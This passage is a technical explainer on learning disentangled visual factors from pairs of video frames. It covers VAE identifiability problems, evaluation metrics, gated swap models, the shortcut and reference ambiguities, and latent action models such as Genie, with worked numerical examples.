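# Learning to separate visual factors from pairs of video frames

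## What it means to separate visual factors, and why single images are not enough

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to describe an image by the separate causes that produced it. In a video of a face under a moving lamp, each frame has many thousands of pixel values, but nearby frames differ only because the lamp has moved, the head has turned slightly, or both. A list with separate entries for the lamp's direction, the head's pose, the person's identity and the expression would be a much shorter description than the pixels. A user could also change one entry, such as the lamp's direction, without changing the others. Researchers want neural networks to find such descriptions without labels such as the lamp's recorded position in each frame. One family of methods learns from pairs of nearby video frames because of a negative result about learning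 from single images.

### Factors, codes and autoencoders

A factor of variation is one independent cause of how an image looks. In the running example, the lamp's direction is one factor and the head's pose is another. These factors are hard to find in raw pixels because moving the lamp changes nearly every pixel of the face, and so does turning the head. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) pointed out in *Representation Learning* that light sources, shapes and surface materials also interact, so a shadow can look like an object's edge.

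An encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a latent code, and a decoder network turns the code back into an image. Each number is a component of the code. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the reconstruction error, which is the mismatch between the original image and the rebuilt one.

The variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, adds randomness and a penalty. Its encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each component. The training procedure draws a code at random from that distribution, and the decoder has to rebuild the image from the draw. The penalty grows as the encoder's distribution departs from a fixed reference distribution, the prior. In the standard version the prior is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean zero and variance one in every component, all components independent. For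 an image x and a code z, training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from the prior p, and so limits how much information the code can carry.

### What counts as disentangled

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) gives the definition this literature mostly uses. In a disentangled code, the factors match one-to-one with components, or with non-overlapping groups of components, so varying one factor while the others stay fixed changes exactly one component or group. Any other code is entangled. *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (Whitney, 2016) illustrates the difference with indoor video. If the code has a component for whether the lights are on, flicking the switch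 changes only that number, whereas it changes every raw pixel value. The definition allows groups because some factors are hard to represent with one number. For example, a sine and a cosine describe the direction of a lamp circling the head more smoothly than a single angle, which jumps once every full turn.

An invariant code differs from a disentangled one, although people often want them for similar reasons. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (Desjardins, Courville and Bengio, 2012) considered the task of recognising expressions in photographs of faces, where identity may dominate the pixels. A code invariant to identity discards it, whereas a disentangled code keeps identity and expression in separate parts and so can also be used for face recognition. Bengio, Courville and Vincent preferred to keep as much information as is practical, since one can seldom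 tell in advance which factors a later task will need.

Disentanglement is easy to confuse with the weaker property that each factor can be predicted by a linear readout, which is a weighted sum of the code's components fitted to that factor. Even if one weighted sum gives the lamp's direction and another gives the pose, every component may still be a blend of the two. Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, asked for the stronger property that a readout ideally depends on only a few components. This matters for editing, because moving the lamp with a blended code means changing many components in the right proportions, and finding those proportions takes labelled images.

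### Two Gaussian factors and a turn of 45 degrees

Whether the factors can be recovered from images alone is a question of identifiability. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define a model as identifiable if two different parameter settings never produce the same distribution of data. They use a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so μ and σ can't be worked out separately from any number of tosses. Researchers use a slightly weaker definition for visual factors. The factors are identifiable if any model that fits the data perfectly must recover them up to differences that leave each factor in its own component,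 such as a change of order, a flipped sign or a stretched scale.

Now let the lamp's direction z₁ and the head's pose z₂, each measured from its average position in suitable units, be independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one. A decoder g draws the picture x = g(z₁, z₂). Turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Each new number again has mean zero and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent, because they are jointly Gaussian. The density of the original pair depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the centre, which equals u₁² + u₂². The cloud of points is therefore round and has no preferred axes.

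A second decoder can undo the turn before it draws anything:

g′(u₁, u₂) = g((u₁ − u₂)/√2, (u₁ + u₂)/√2).

When its inputs are independent standard Gaussians, g′ produces every set of face pictures with the same probability as g. But raising u₁ by one unit moves the lamp and turns the head by 0.71 units each. Even infinitely many photographs would give no evidence for preferring g to g′. This is the rotation ambiguity. A method can recover the right space of factors but not which directions in it are the individual factors. The standard prior of the variational autoencoder is this same rotationally symmetric Gaussian, and Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti criticise such models for reintroducing the old problem.

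The Gaussian shape is the source of the problem in one special case, when the data are a linear mixture of independent sources, as when several microphones record several speakers. Non-Gaussian sources are then identifiable, and a classical method called independent component analysis (ICA) separates them. But images are not linear mixtures of lamp and pose, and Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that with general decoders, non-Gaussian factors are not identifiable either. Their theorem covers any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. For all of these, infinitely many one-to-one maps mix every factor into every component but leave the joint distribution unchanged. For example, two uniformly distributed factors can be mixed by stretching each into a Gaussian,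 rotating the pair by 45 degrees, and squashing the results back into uniform variables. A flexible decoder can compensate for this mixing and produce the same images.

Suppose a method, given only single images, finds a code that is perfectly disentangled for the factors z. A different set of factors, u, could produce the same distribution of images. The method would then return the same code, but that code would be entangled with respect to u. More data does not help, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explicitly extends the point to infinite data.

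The result has a precursor in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999), which generalised a construction that Darmois had published in 1952. For any two pixels, suppose we take all images with the same brightness at the first pixel and rank them by brightness at the second. The rank, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is uniformly distributed whatever the first pixel's brightness, so it is independent of the first pixel. A model required only to find statistically independent factors could therefore treat the first pixel's brightness as a factor of the scene. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) rightly call this outcome absurd in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*. Locatello and colleagues added an explicit construction of two sets of factors that are completely entangled with each other.

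### Measuring separation

The simplest test of separation is to change one component, hold the others fixed, and look at the image the decoder produces. Whitney varied the lighting component of a face model's 200-component code, held the other 199 fixed, and got the same face under different lighting. The network had been trained on batches of pictures in which a known factor varied, so it did not discover the lighting component without supervision. Such pictures are persuasive but hard to compare across models. Numerical measures require the true factor values, which is a main reason so much of the evidence in this field comes from rendered scenes, where those values are known.

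Three measures matter most here, and the turned code (u₁, u₂) separates them neatly.

To compute the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), researchers take the absolute correlation between every true factor and every component, use an assignment algorithm to find the best one-to-one matching of factors to components, and average the correlations of the matched pairs, as *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025) describes. They use rank correlation if the model may have distorted a factor's scale nonlinearly. In the turned code, every factor correlates at 0.71 with every component, so the MCC is a fairly high 71 percent even though the code separates nothing.

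For each factor, the mutual information gap is the normalised difference between the information that the most informative component carries about it and the information that the second most informative component carries. In the turned code, both components are equally informative about the lamp, so the gap is zero.

R squared (R²) is the share of a factor's variance that a readout, usually linear, explains. Here z₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 exactly, so the rotated code scores 100 percent, which means we cannot use R² to tell a disentangled code from a linear blend of the same factors.

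*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested these and other measures on hand-built codes, so that any wrong score came from the measure and not from training. MCC was misleading in several ordinary situations. It approached 100 percent for linearly mixed codes when the true factors were strongly correlated. It stayed at 100 percent when the code had dropped all factors but one, because it scores only the matched pairs. It reached 83 percent for pure noise when the code had half as many components as there were test samples, whereas R² stayed near zero for noise throughout. MCC can also be too low. When a sine and a cosine together encode a factor, it counts only one of them, and it scored near 85 percent although the factor was fully recoverable. A high MCC is therefore good evidence only when the factors are independent, there are many more test images than components,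 and the code has as many components as there are factors.

Locatello and colleagues tested label-free learning with six measures, including the mutual information gap. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets of simple objects, using six variants of the variational autoencoder, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points. On average, the choice of variant explained 37 percent of the variance in the scores, variant and strength together explained 59 percent, and the random starting point accounted for the remainder. Some runs separated the factors well, but it was hard to identify them without labels because reconstruction error and other quantities that need no labels did not consistently track separation. Settings chosen for their high score on one data set and one measure did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7 percent of trials on the same data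 set and measure, but in only 54.9 percent when both changed.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof concerns arbitrary decoders and data, but real images may have structure that a suitable model can exploit. Locatello and colleagues concluded that success requires built-in biases in the model and data that match them. Help could therefore come from restrictions on how factors shape an image, or from extra information that single images lack.

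An early success belongs to the first kind, although its vocabulary suggests the second. In *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016) multiplied the penalty of the variational autoencoder by a weight β. With β = 4 and ten components, they trained it on 737,280 pictures of a heart, an oval or a square, covering every combination of 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations. Five components became informative, one each for horizontal position, vertical position and size, and two for rotation. With β = 0, the code was entangled. Good separation often came with blurry reconstructions, so choosing models by sharpness would have favoured those that separated the factors poorly.

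Higgins and colleagues credited part of this to "data continuity", meaning that the training set samples each factor's values densely, so every picture has near neighbours that differ by a small shift or rotation. When they thinned out the values, separation got worse. The smaller data set alone did not explain the drop, because a subset of about 55 percent that kept the dense sampling still worked. Data continuity does not involve time, and the order of the images did not matter because the training batches were drawn at random. Temporal continuity, in contrast, depends on the order of the frames in a video and is lost if they are shuffled.

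The round Gaussian prior does not explain why the learned axes lined up with the factors. Higgins and colleagues found this alignment very common but admitted that nothing guaranteed it. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, offer a possible explanation. They assume that a small change in one factor always alters the image in a direction at right angles, in pixel space, to the change that any other factor causes, and that factors have no joint effect that is absent when each varies alone. Under these and some technical conditions, they prove that single images are enough to identify independent factors if at most one is Gaussian. Earlier work that they cite found that variational autoencoders implicitly favour such right-angled effects. Single images can therefore suffice when these conditions hold. However, the theorem does not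 cover the face with two Gaussian factors, and the pixel changes from turning a head may not be at right angles to those from moving a lamp, since a turned head also catches the light differently. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026) objects to a more general assumption of the ICA tradition, that no two codes decode to the same image.

The other way to avoid the impossibility results is to use extra signal, and Locatello and colleagues named temporal structure as a particularly promising source. The impossibility arguments rely on each image being an independent draw, but the frames of a video depend on one another. With video, the factors must be independent of each other across time lags as well as within each frame. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that this places many more constraints on a candidate code.

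Informally, a frame pair (two images of one scene at nearby times) shows which aspects of the image changed together and which stayed the same. Suppose the lamp moves by one unit while the head stays still. The true code goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0), but the turned code goes from (0, 0) to (0.71, −0.71), so both of its components change although only the lamp moved. A preference for codes in which few components change between frames therefore counts against the turned axes. Two unrelated photographs would not reveal this difference. Locatello, Poole and colleagues give the example of a robot arm on camera, where some joint angles differ between two close frames and others do not. The pair needs no label for which joints moved, but some factors must stay fixed some of the time. If the lamp and the head always moved together, the pairs would not help separate them. One early way to build this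 preference into a network was to make the decoder reconstruct the later frame from the earlier frame's code, with a gate that allowed only a few values to change.

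## Rebuilding the later frame from the earlier one and a few new values

The gate grew out of an earlier network that needed more help in training. In *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network*, Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues (2015) modeled a disentangled code on computer graphics. A graphics program turns a short list of settings, such as an object's position and the direction of the light, into a picture. The researchers trained a decoder to do the same, with the latent code as its settings. To tie each setting to its own component of the code, they controlled what varied in each batch of training pictures.

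### Batches in which one known factor varies

The network is a variational autoencoder for greyscale face pictures of 150 by 150 pixels, with a code of 200 components. Kulkarni and colleagues reserved component 1 for the face's azimuth (its horizontal angle), component 2 for its elevation (its vertical angle relative to the camera) and component 3 for the azimuth of the light. The other 197 were for everything else, such as identity, shape and expression. They rendered the pictures from a 3D face model, so they could make batches of 20 faces in which only one of these things varied. A lighting batch, for example, showed one face in one pose under 20 different lights.

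In a training step on a lighting batch, the encoder produces 20 codes. In each code, the procedure replaces every component except the third with that component's average over the batch, which Kulkarni and colleagues call clamping. The decoder then rebuilds the 20 pictures from the altered codes. Because these differ only in component 3, the decoder can reproduce the changing light only by using that component.

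Clamping trains the decoder to read the light from component 3, but the encoder must also learn to keep information about the light out of the other 199 components. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would change the error. Component 3 keeps its ordinary gradient, but the procedure replaces each clamped component's gradient with the difference between the component and its batch average, divided by 100. If component 57 is 1.0 for one picture and averages 0.8 over the batch, its substitute gradient is (1.0 − 0.8)/100 = 0.002, which moves the encoder towards a slightly lower value for that picture. Over many batches, component 57 learns to stay the same when only the light changes. Kulkarni and colleagues divided by 100 because a larger substitute gradient can overwhelm the training to reconstruct the pictures.

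They trained on about 12,000 batches. For each batch that varied the light, they used one that varied azimuth, one that varied elevation and about ten that showed different faces in the same pose and light, because the 197 remaining components needed more training. Afterwards, changing one component could turn an unseen face, and changing another could relight it. The encoder's values for test images also followed the true angles, except that the azimuth component jumped at 0 degrees, where the face looks straight ahead. Chairs were harder. After training on about 1,200 chairs with only azimuth singled out, the network rotated some of the 150 unseen chairs smoothly but produced only a few distinct views of others.

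To show that the batches mattered, Kulkarni and colleagues trained the same network without them, found the component that varied most when a face turned, and changed only that component. The resulting new views were poor. Three reviewers, whose reports are on the NeurIPS page for *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network*, considered the comparison too easy, and one called it "a bit of a straw man". An ordinary network may spread azimuth over many components, so a fair test would fit a weighted sum of them and vary that instead. Kulkarni and colleagues promised to add this test, but Whitney's thesis of early 2016 still reports only the single-component comparison. The experiment therefore shows that azimuth does not end up in one component without the batches, but not how much worse the ordinary code would be if the right weighted sum were used.

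Another reviewer doubted that the method could work on real photographs, where nobody knows the true angles. Kulkarni and colleagues replied that it needs only batches in which a single factor changes, such as photographs of one object under different lights, and never uses the angles. But someone still has to sort the pictures into these batches and label each with the factor that varies, because the label determines which components the procedure clamps. Frame pairs are a natural substitute for the sorted batches, but they have no such labels.

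### A gate in place of the label

Whitney ended the thesis by proposing that a second network work out which factors change in each frame. Whitney, Chang and colleagues built a model along these lines in *Understanding Visual Concepts with Continuation Learning* (2016), which they presented in the ICLR workshop track. The model takes a pair of frames as input.

One encoder turns the earlier frame into a code h and the later frame into a code h′. A small network called the gating head receives both codes and selects one position, i. The model then builds a combined code h̃ by copying h and replacing its i-th component with the later value:

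h̃ᵢ = h′ᵢ, and h̃ⱼ = hⱼ for every other j.

The decoder turns h̃ into an image, and training reduces the mismatch between that image and the actual later frame. The decoder never receives the rest of h′, so anything new in the later frame can reach it only through one number and the choice of position.

This is close to clamping with a batch of two, except that the unselected components take their value from the earlier frame instead of from an average, and the gating head makes the choice that previously depended on a label. A separate gradient no longer pulls the unselected components together, but the shared encoder indirectly has some of the same effect. If only the light changes, the model discards the later frame's elevation component, so an error in it doesn't affect the reconstruction for that pair. But the same encoder also processes earlier frames, whose elevation component usually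 passes straight to the decoder, where an error would spoil the picture.

A numerical example shows why the swap favours separate components. Suppose the light's direction goes from 0.2 to 0.9 between the two frames, while the face's elevation stays at 0.5. If one component holds the light and another the elevation, the code goes from (0.2, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.5). Swapping only the light component then gives a combined code of (0.9, 0.5), which matches the later frame's code exactly.

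Now let the two components hold the sum and the difference instead:

s = (light + elevation)/√2 and d = (light − elevation)/√2.

This is the kind of 45-degree turn that single images cannot rule out. Between the frames, s goes from 0.7/√2 to 1.4/√2, and d goes from −0.3/√2 to 0.4/√2. Both components change, but the gate passes only one. If it passes s, the decoder receives the new sum with the old difference, and these correspond to

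light = (1.4 − 0.3)/2 = 0.55 and elevation = (1.4 + 0.3)/2 = 0.85.

The rebuilt face has the wrong lighting and has tilted, although the real face did not move. Swapping the difference instead gives no better result.

| Code and swap | Light | Elevation |
|---|---|---|
| True later frame | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Separate components, light swapped | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Sum and difference, sum swapped | 0.55 | 0.85 |
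| Sum and difference, difference swapped | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Either swap on the mixed code leaves an error of 0.245, measured as squared distance from the true factor values. That is half the 0.49 that would remain with no swap. The separate code leaves no error. The preference for the separate code comes entirely from the pair of frames and the narrow gate.

### From a soft choice to a hard one

It is hard to train a model to select exactly one component. To learn whether another choice would have been better, the model would have to decode the frame again with that choice, up to 200 times per pair for a code of 200 components. Methods that estimate the gradient from random trials avoid this repeated decoding, but Whitney's thesis describes them as slow and unreliable. A soft choice is much easier to train. The gating head gives every component a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights summing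 to one, and the model can adjust all of them after a single pass through the decoder. But a soft gate lets part of many later values through at once, which weakens the pressure to keep each change in one component.

Whitney and colleagues start with the soft choice and harden it gradually. This is a continuation method, which first solves an easier optimisation problem, then converts it step by step into the original one while tracking the solution. The "continuation" in the paper's title refers to this technique, not to continuing a video.

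The hardening has two ingredients, noise and a rising exponent. The procedure adds a small random number εᵢ to each weight wᵢ, raises the result to a power γ, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one:

wᵢ → (wᵢ + εᵢ)^γ / Σⱼ (wⱼ + εⱼ)^γ.

Both the thesis and the paper print the formula without noise in the denominator, but the thesis's example includes it there. The exponent grows in proportion to the number of passes through the training data. In the thesis's example, the network gives two components equal weights of 0.5, and noise changes them to 0.49 and 0.51. An exponent of 1 leaves these weights unchanged, 10 gives 0.40 and 0.60, and 100 gives 0.018 and 0.982, so a small random difference ends up selecting one component almost completely.

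The exponent alone would not be enough, because the network could learn to cancel it. To keep a 70/30 split at an exponent of 100, it would only have to output 0.5021 and 0.4979. Noise makes this unreliable. If it lowers the first weight by 0.01 and raises the second by the same amount, the result is about 0.04 and 0.96 instead of 0.7 and 0.3. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 are far enough apart that the same noise barely changes the result. Late in training, the network can therefore produce a predictable result only by giving one component a clearly larger weight.

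Whitney's thesis developed the technique for a different task. A controller network chose among small function networks that had to learn eight operations on lists of numbers, such as swapping a list's two halves. With noise and sharpening, the controller came to use one function per input. Without them, it blended many functions, and the outputs were equally accurate. This is good evidence that the hardening itself can produce a clean division, although the controller's task was easier because a label specified the operation. For images, Whitney and colleagues report that the gate's choices became fully binary by the end of training, but they don't compare this gate with one that stayed soft.

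### Breakout and synthetic faces

The first data set was consecutive frames from Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A trained game-playing network produced the footage. Whitney and colleagues used three gating heads, so three components of the later code could reach the decoder. After training, changing one component moved the paddle, and changing another altered the number of remaining lives in the score bar. The paper has no pictures of a component changing the ball or the bricks.

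The second data set used the same 3D face model as the 2015 work. Each pair showed the same face with exactly one of lighting, elevation or azimuth changed, and the model had a single gate. One component came to control the direction of the light and another the elevation. A third controlled the azimuth, but not smoothly. Angles are hard to represent with a single number, and the gate is probably not the main cause, because the 2015 network's azimuth component also had a jump, even though a label had assigned that component to azimuth from the start.

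These pictures come from test images, which makes them better evidence than pictures of the training data, but they are the only evidence in the paper. The paper reports no measure of separation and no comparison with the same autoencoder trained without a gate, so the pictures cannot show how much the gate contributed. They also test only the decoder. Adjusting a component by hand can change only the light, yet the encoder can still give that component a different value when the same light falls on a tilted face. Encoding faces that differ only in elevation would show whether the lighting component keeps the same value.

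Researchers have since turned swapping into a test. *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2026) replaces the parts of one image's code with those of another's, one after another, and checks whether each step changes a single factor. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) swaps the lasting or moving part of the code between two videos and uses known labels to score the decoded results. Tests like these would have quantified the 2016 claims.

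The face experiment did not label which factor had changed, but its setup still helped the model, because exactly one factor changed in each pair and the number of gates matched. Whitney and colleagues credit "temporal continuity" for the result, but the pairs were rendered images, not neighbouring frames of a video. The loss also ignores how far a factor moves, so a light that goes from 0.2 to 0.9 is as easy to handle as one that goes from 0.2 to 0.21. The model relies instead on sparse change, the assumption that only some factors change between two frames. Locatello, Poole and colleagues later proved what pairs of this kind can guarantee.

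### When changes and gates do not match

Suppose the light goes from 0.2 to 0.5 while the elevation goes from 0.5 to 0.8. If each factor has its own component and the gate allows one swap, every swap leaves one factor wrong. If the components instead encode the sum and difference of the two factors, one swap is enough, because both factors rise by 0.3 and only the sum changes. If most pairs looked like this, training would favour this mixed code, unlike in the earlier example. The gate aligns components with whatever tends to change on its own in the data, which may not be what a person would call a factor.

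Too many gates cause a different problem. With two gates, the model can swap both the sum and the difference, so the mixed code rebuilds the later frame perfectly even when only the light has changed. The loss then does not favor separate components. In Breakout, three gates are too many for a quiet moment, which may change only the ball's two coordinates, and too few for a hit, which can change the ball, the paddle, a brick and the score together. Single components still controlled the paddle and the lives, which is encouraging, but the argument from the swap does not fully explain this result.

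A later method, *SW-VAE* (Zhu, Xie and Abd-Almageed, 2022), generates pairs of images that differ in at most k factors. Its variational autoencoder compares the two images' codes, treats the k components that differ most as the changed ones, and swaps the rest between the images. If the swapped components hold unchanged factors, the rebuilt images should stay the same, so training penalises any change.

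On simple shapes, the mutual information gap, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.42 when the model was given only the maximum number of changed factors and 0.46 when it was given the exact number for each pair. On images of real objects, the scores were 0.36 and 0.48. The best label-free method tested reached 0.21 on the shapes and 0.18 on the real objects. Giving the model the exact number therefore helped on both, and more on the real objects, which are the harder images.

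Starting with the simplest case also helped. In a separate comparison on the shapes, the gap was 0.23 with ordinary training. It rose to 0.44 when the pairs differed in one factor at first and in more later, and to 0.53 when the number of exchanged components also grew gradually. The 2016 face experiment used only the simplest case, with one change per pair. Ordinary video doesn't follow such a schedule, and it doesn't come with the number of changes labeled.

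### Several factors in one component

The worked example compared two codes, but a neural network can learn many others. Each component is a real number, which can hold several factors if the decoder reads it precisely enough. For example, interleaving the digits of a light value of 0.92 and an elevation of 0.57 gives 0.9527. A model could store this number in component 1 and always select that component. The swap would then bring in both the new light and the new elevation, so the rebuilt frame would be right whichever of them had changed. The reconstruction loss would be as low as for a perfectly disentangled code.

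Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017) studied this failure, which they called the "shortcut problem", in *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*. They trained a model on pairs of pictures of the same car from different viewpoints. Its code has one fixed part for the viewpoint and another for the car, and the decoder must rebuild each picture from its own viewpoint part and the other picture's car part. This resembles the gated model, except that the position of the swapped part is known in advance. In the shortcut, the encoder puts a complete description of the picture into the viewpoint part, and the decoder ignores the car part.

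They rendered about 3,000 training cars from 24 viewpoints and gave the viewpoint part 2, 16 or 128 components. Then they combined the viewpoint part of one picture with the car part of another. The results got worse as the viewpoint part grew, because it contained more information about the car. Using fewer components therefore does help keep unrelated information out, and the 2016 model uses the minimum of one.

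Width is not a strict limit, though. Szabó and colleagues had about 80,000 pictures, so a single five-digit number could have given each one its own value. In practice, such codes are hard for networks to learn, because networks tend towards smoother functions. If the digits for elevation and light were interleaved, the decoder would have to change the elevation visibly in response to the fourth decimal place, but keep it fixed through much larger changes that concern only the light.

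The loss rules out simple blends such as the sum and the difference, and the network's smoothness makes packed codes unlikely. But smoothness is only a tendency, as the jumps in the azimuth components show. The variational autoencoder of 2015 also guards against packed codes by adding noise to the code itself. Noise of about 0.001 would destroy the last two digits of 0.9527 and leave only one digit for each factor. The 2016 model lacks this protection because it is an ordinary autoencoder that adds noise to the gate's weights, not to the values that pass through.

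Szabó and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by adding a second network that learns to distinguish real pairs of pictures of one car from pairs in which the decoder made the second picture. The decoder makes that picture from the first picture's car part and the viewpoint part of an unrelated picture. If it ignored the car part, it would draw the wrong car, and the second network could detect the mismatch. With this addition, picture quality no longer depended on the size of the viewpoint part.

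### Swaps between different faces

Even without packing, a component may mean different things in different scenes. Szabó and colleagues proved that training on their pairs cannot rule this out, and called the problem the reference ambiguity. Suppose there are two types of car, and all azimuths from −180 to 180 degrees are equally likely. An encoder could store the azimuth unchanged for the first type and with its sign reversed for the second. Both pictures in a training pair show the same car, so the decoder can apply the right convention and rebuild every picture perfectly. The error appears only when someone copies the viewpoint from one type of car to the other, which turns the second car the wrong way.

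The face pairs of 2016 have the same gap. Each pair shows a single face, so the lighting component could run from left to right for some people and from right to left for others without increasing the training error. The components for the three factors that do change within pairs are less likely to depend on one another. If the lighting component reversed its meaning when the face tilted upwards, a pair in which only the elevation crossed that point would need two swaps, which the single gate could not make.

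The 2015 network was trained on batches of different faces under the same light, which pushed it to encode light the same way for every face. Clamping replaced the lighting component of all 20 faces with their average, and the decoder had to draw the correct light on each face from that average. If the network had encoded the light as 0.6 for half the faces and −0.6 for the other half, the average would have been zero and the information would have been lost. Removing the label also removed these batches, which had provided the only direct pressure to use one convention for all faces.

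How often the ambiguity occurs depends on the data. Szabó and colleagues did not see it for cars on a white background. When they placed a random photograph behind each car, most viewpoints were still right, but some were wrong. Whitney and colleagues do not report copying a component from one face to another, which is the test that would reveal the ambiguity.

Their gate passes on a factor's new value, so a component copied from another scene brings that scene's value with it. Recent video models instead pass on a code for the change itself. *A Frame is Worth One Token* (2026) uses one token for each new frame, and *Semantic Delta Tokens for Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) uses 32 tokens for each third of a second.

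## Coding the change itself: latent actions

A latent action is a small code for what happened between two frames, such as "the paddle moved left by two columns". A latent action model learns such codes with two networks. An encoder reads the earlier frame x and the later frame x′ and outputs the code z. A forward model then rebuilds the later frame from the earlier frame and the code:

z = E(x, x′) and x̂′ = F(x, z).

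Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, trained both networks together to reduce the squared difference between the rebuilt frame x̂′ and the real one. They wanted to teach software to act by watching videos, which rarely come with a record of the commands that produced the movement. Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *From Video to Control*, count latent actions as one of three main ways to learn robot control from such videos.

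### A step or a value

The 2016 gate, in contrast, passes on a factor's new value. Suppose the paddle in Breakout moves from column 9 to column 7 in one clip and from column 5 to column 3 in another. The gate passes on a different value each time, although the player made the same move. A latent action can be the same in both clips and can be applied to a paddle in another position.

| | From 9 to 7 | From 5 to 3 | Reused on a paddle at 11 |
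|---|---|---|---|
| Gated component | "at column 7" | "at column 3" | lands at 7 or 3 |
| Latent action | "left by two" | "left by two" | lands at 9 |

The drawback is that a latent action does not contain the paddle's position, which the model takes from the earlier frame. So a latent action model can at best separate the ways in which scenes change, rather than the factors of a scene.

Nor does the reconstruction loss require the code to be a step. The forward model sees the earlier frame, so "column 7" would serve it as well as "left by two". Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, worked this out for models in which both networks are linear. For any number α, the encoder can output

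z = (x′ − x) + αx,

and the forward model can compensate with x̂′ = z + (1 − α)x. For the move from 9 to 7, α = 0 gives the step, −2, and α = 1 gives the destination, 7. With α = 0.5 the code is 2.5, a blend of the two. All of them rebuild the later frame perfectly. Zhang and colleagues found that training on altered copies of the frames reduces the earlier frame's share in the code.

Some recent methods require codes to add up like displacements. If the paddle goes from 9 to 7 and then to 5, the steps −2 and −2 add up to −4, the code for the whole move. Destination codes don't meet this requirement, because the two steps are coded 7 and 5, which don't add up to 5, the code for the whole move. However, a code that is always zero does meet it. *Algebraic Consistency Alone Does Not Certify Temporal Structure in Latent Action Models* (2026) reports that one such method collapsed to zero in its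 original form, and that others added penalties or action labels to prevent this.

Another option is a forward model that predicts only the change and adds it to the earlier frame's features, as in *Reconstructing Is Not Acting* (2026). But this model also receives the earlier frame, so the code could still encode the later state, and the model could subtract the earlier state to get the change. The paper points out that reconstruction does not specify which cues the code should take from the two frames.

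### Keeping the code small

If the code is large, the encoder can copy the whole later frame into it and the forward model can output the copy, the same kind of shortcut that Szabó and colleagues found. Researchers prevent this by giving the code few components, restricting it to a short list of allowed codes, or penalising the information it carries.

In their linear analysis, Zhang and colleagues prove that if the change between frames is uncorrelated with the earlier frame, training amounts to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. If the paddle's moves have a variance of 4 and a flickering background has a variance of 9, in separate directions, a code with one component will record the flicker, because that leaves an error of 4 instead of 9. A code with few components therefore keeps the largest changes, whether or not anyone caused them on purpose.

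The best-known example of a short list is Genie, a system that turned a picture into a playable two-dimensional game. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained it on 30,000 hours of internet videos of platform games, without any record of the players' button presses. Its encoder reads all frames so far and the next one, and the training procedure replaces the encoder's output with the nearest of eight entries in a learned codebook. Each step can therefore carry at most three bits, which helps to favour codes for moves over codes for destinations. If a paddle has twelve possible columns and three possible moves, coding the moves takes only three entries, while coding the destinations would take twelve.

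The forward model in this part of Genie is used only to train the codes. After training, Bruce and colleagues discarded it and the encoder but kept the codebook. A person then picks one of the eight codes at each moment, and a separate, much larger network generates the next frame. Bruce and colleagues compare learning what the codes do to learning the buttons on a new controller.

Control was measured by how much closer generated frames came to the real ones when the model used codes inferred from the real video instead of random codes. On the game videos, the inferred codes were better by 1.91 decibels when the encoder read raw pixels, but by only 1.33 when it read compressed frames, perhaps because the compression had lost some of the movement. This measure shows that the codes affect the picture, but destination codes would also do well on it.

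CoinRun, a game almost certainly absent from the training videos, provides better evidence that the codes kept their meaning. Bruce and colleagues used the encoder to label videos of an expert player, trained a network to predict those labels, and translated the codes into real button presses with as few as 200 labelled examples. The resulting player performed as well as one trained on the expert's recorded actions. Since the translation did not use the current frame, it could work only if each code meant much the same thing throughout the game. *GR00T N1* (2025) gives a similar example from robotics, where clips retrieved by similar latent actions show robots and people with eight different bodies all moving the right arm to the left.

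Eight codes are too few for ordinary video, where people dance and cars enter the picture. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares codebooks with continuous codes of 128 components, limited by either the penalty of the variational autoencoder or a sparsity penalty, which pushes most components towards zero. With either penalty, the researchers could tune the amount of information in the code over a wide range, and the continuous codes could capture a man walking into the scene. The codebook models could not capture this, and their predictions were hardly better than those of a model with no code. But Garrido and colleagues warn that the lowest prediction error is not always desirable, since a code that can hold more information can also hold swaying leaves or, at worst, the whole next frame.

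### What makes a code keep its meaning

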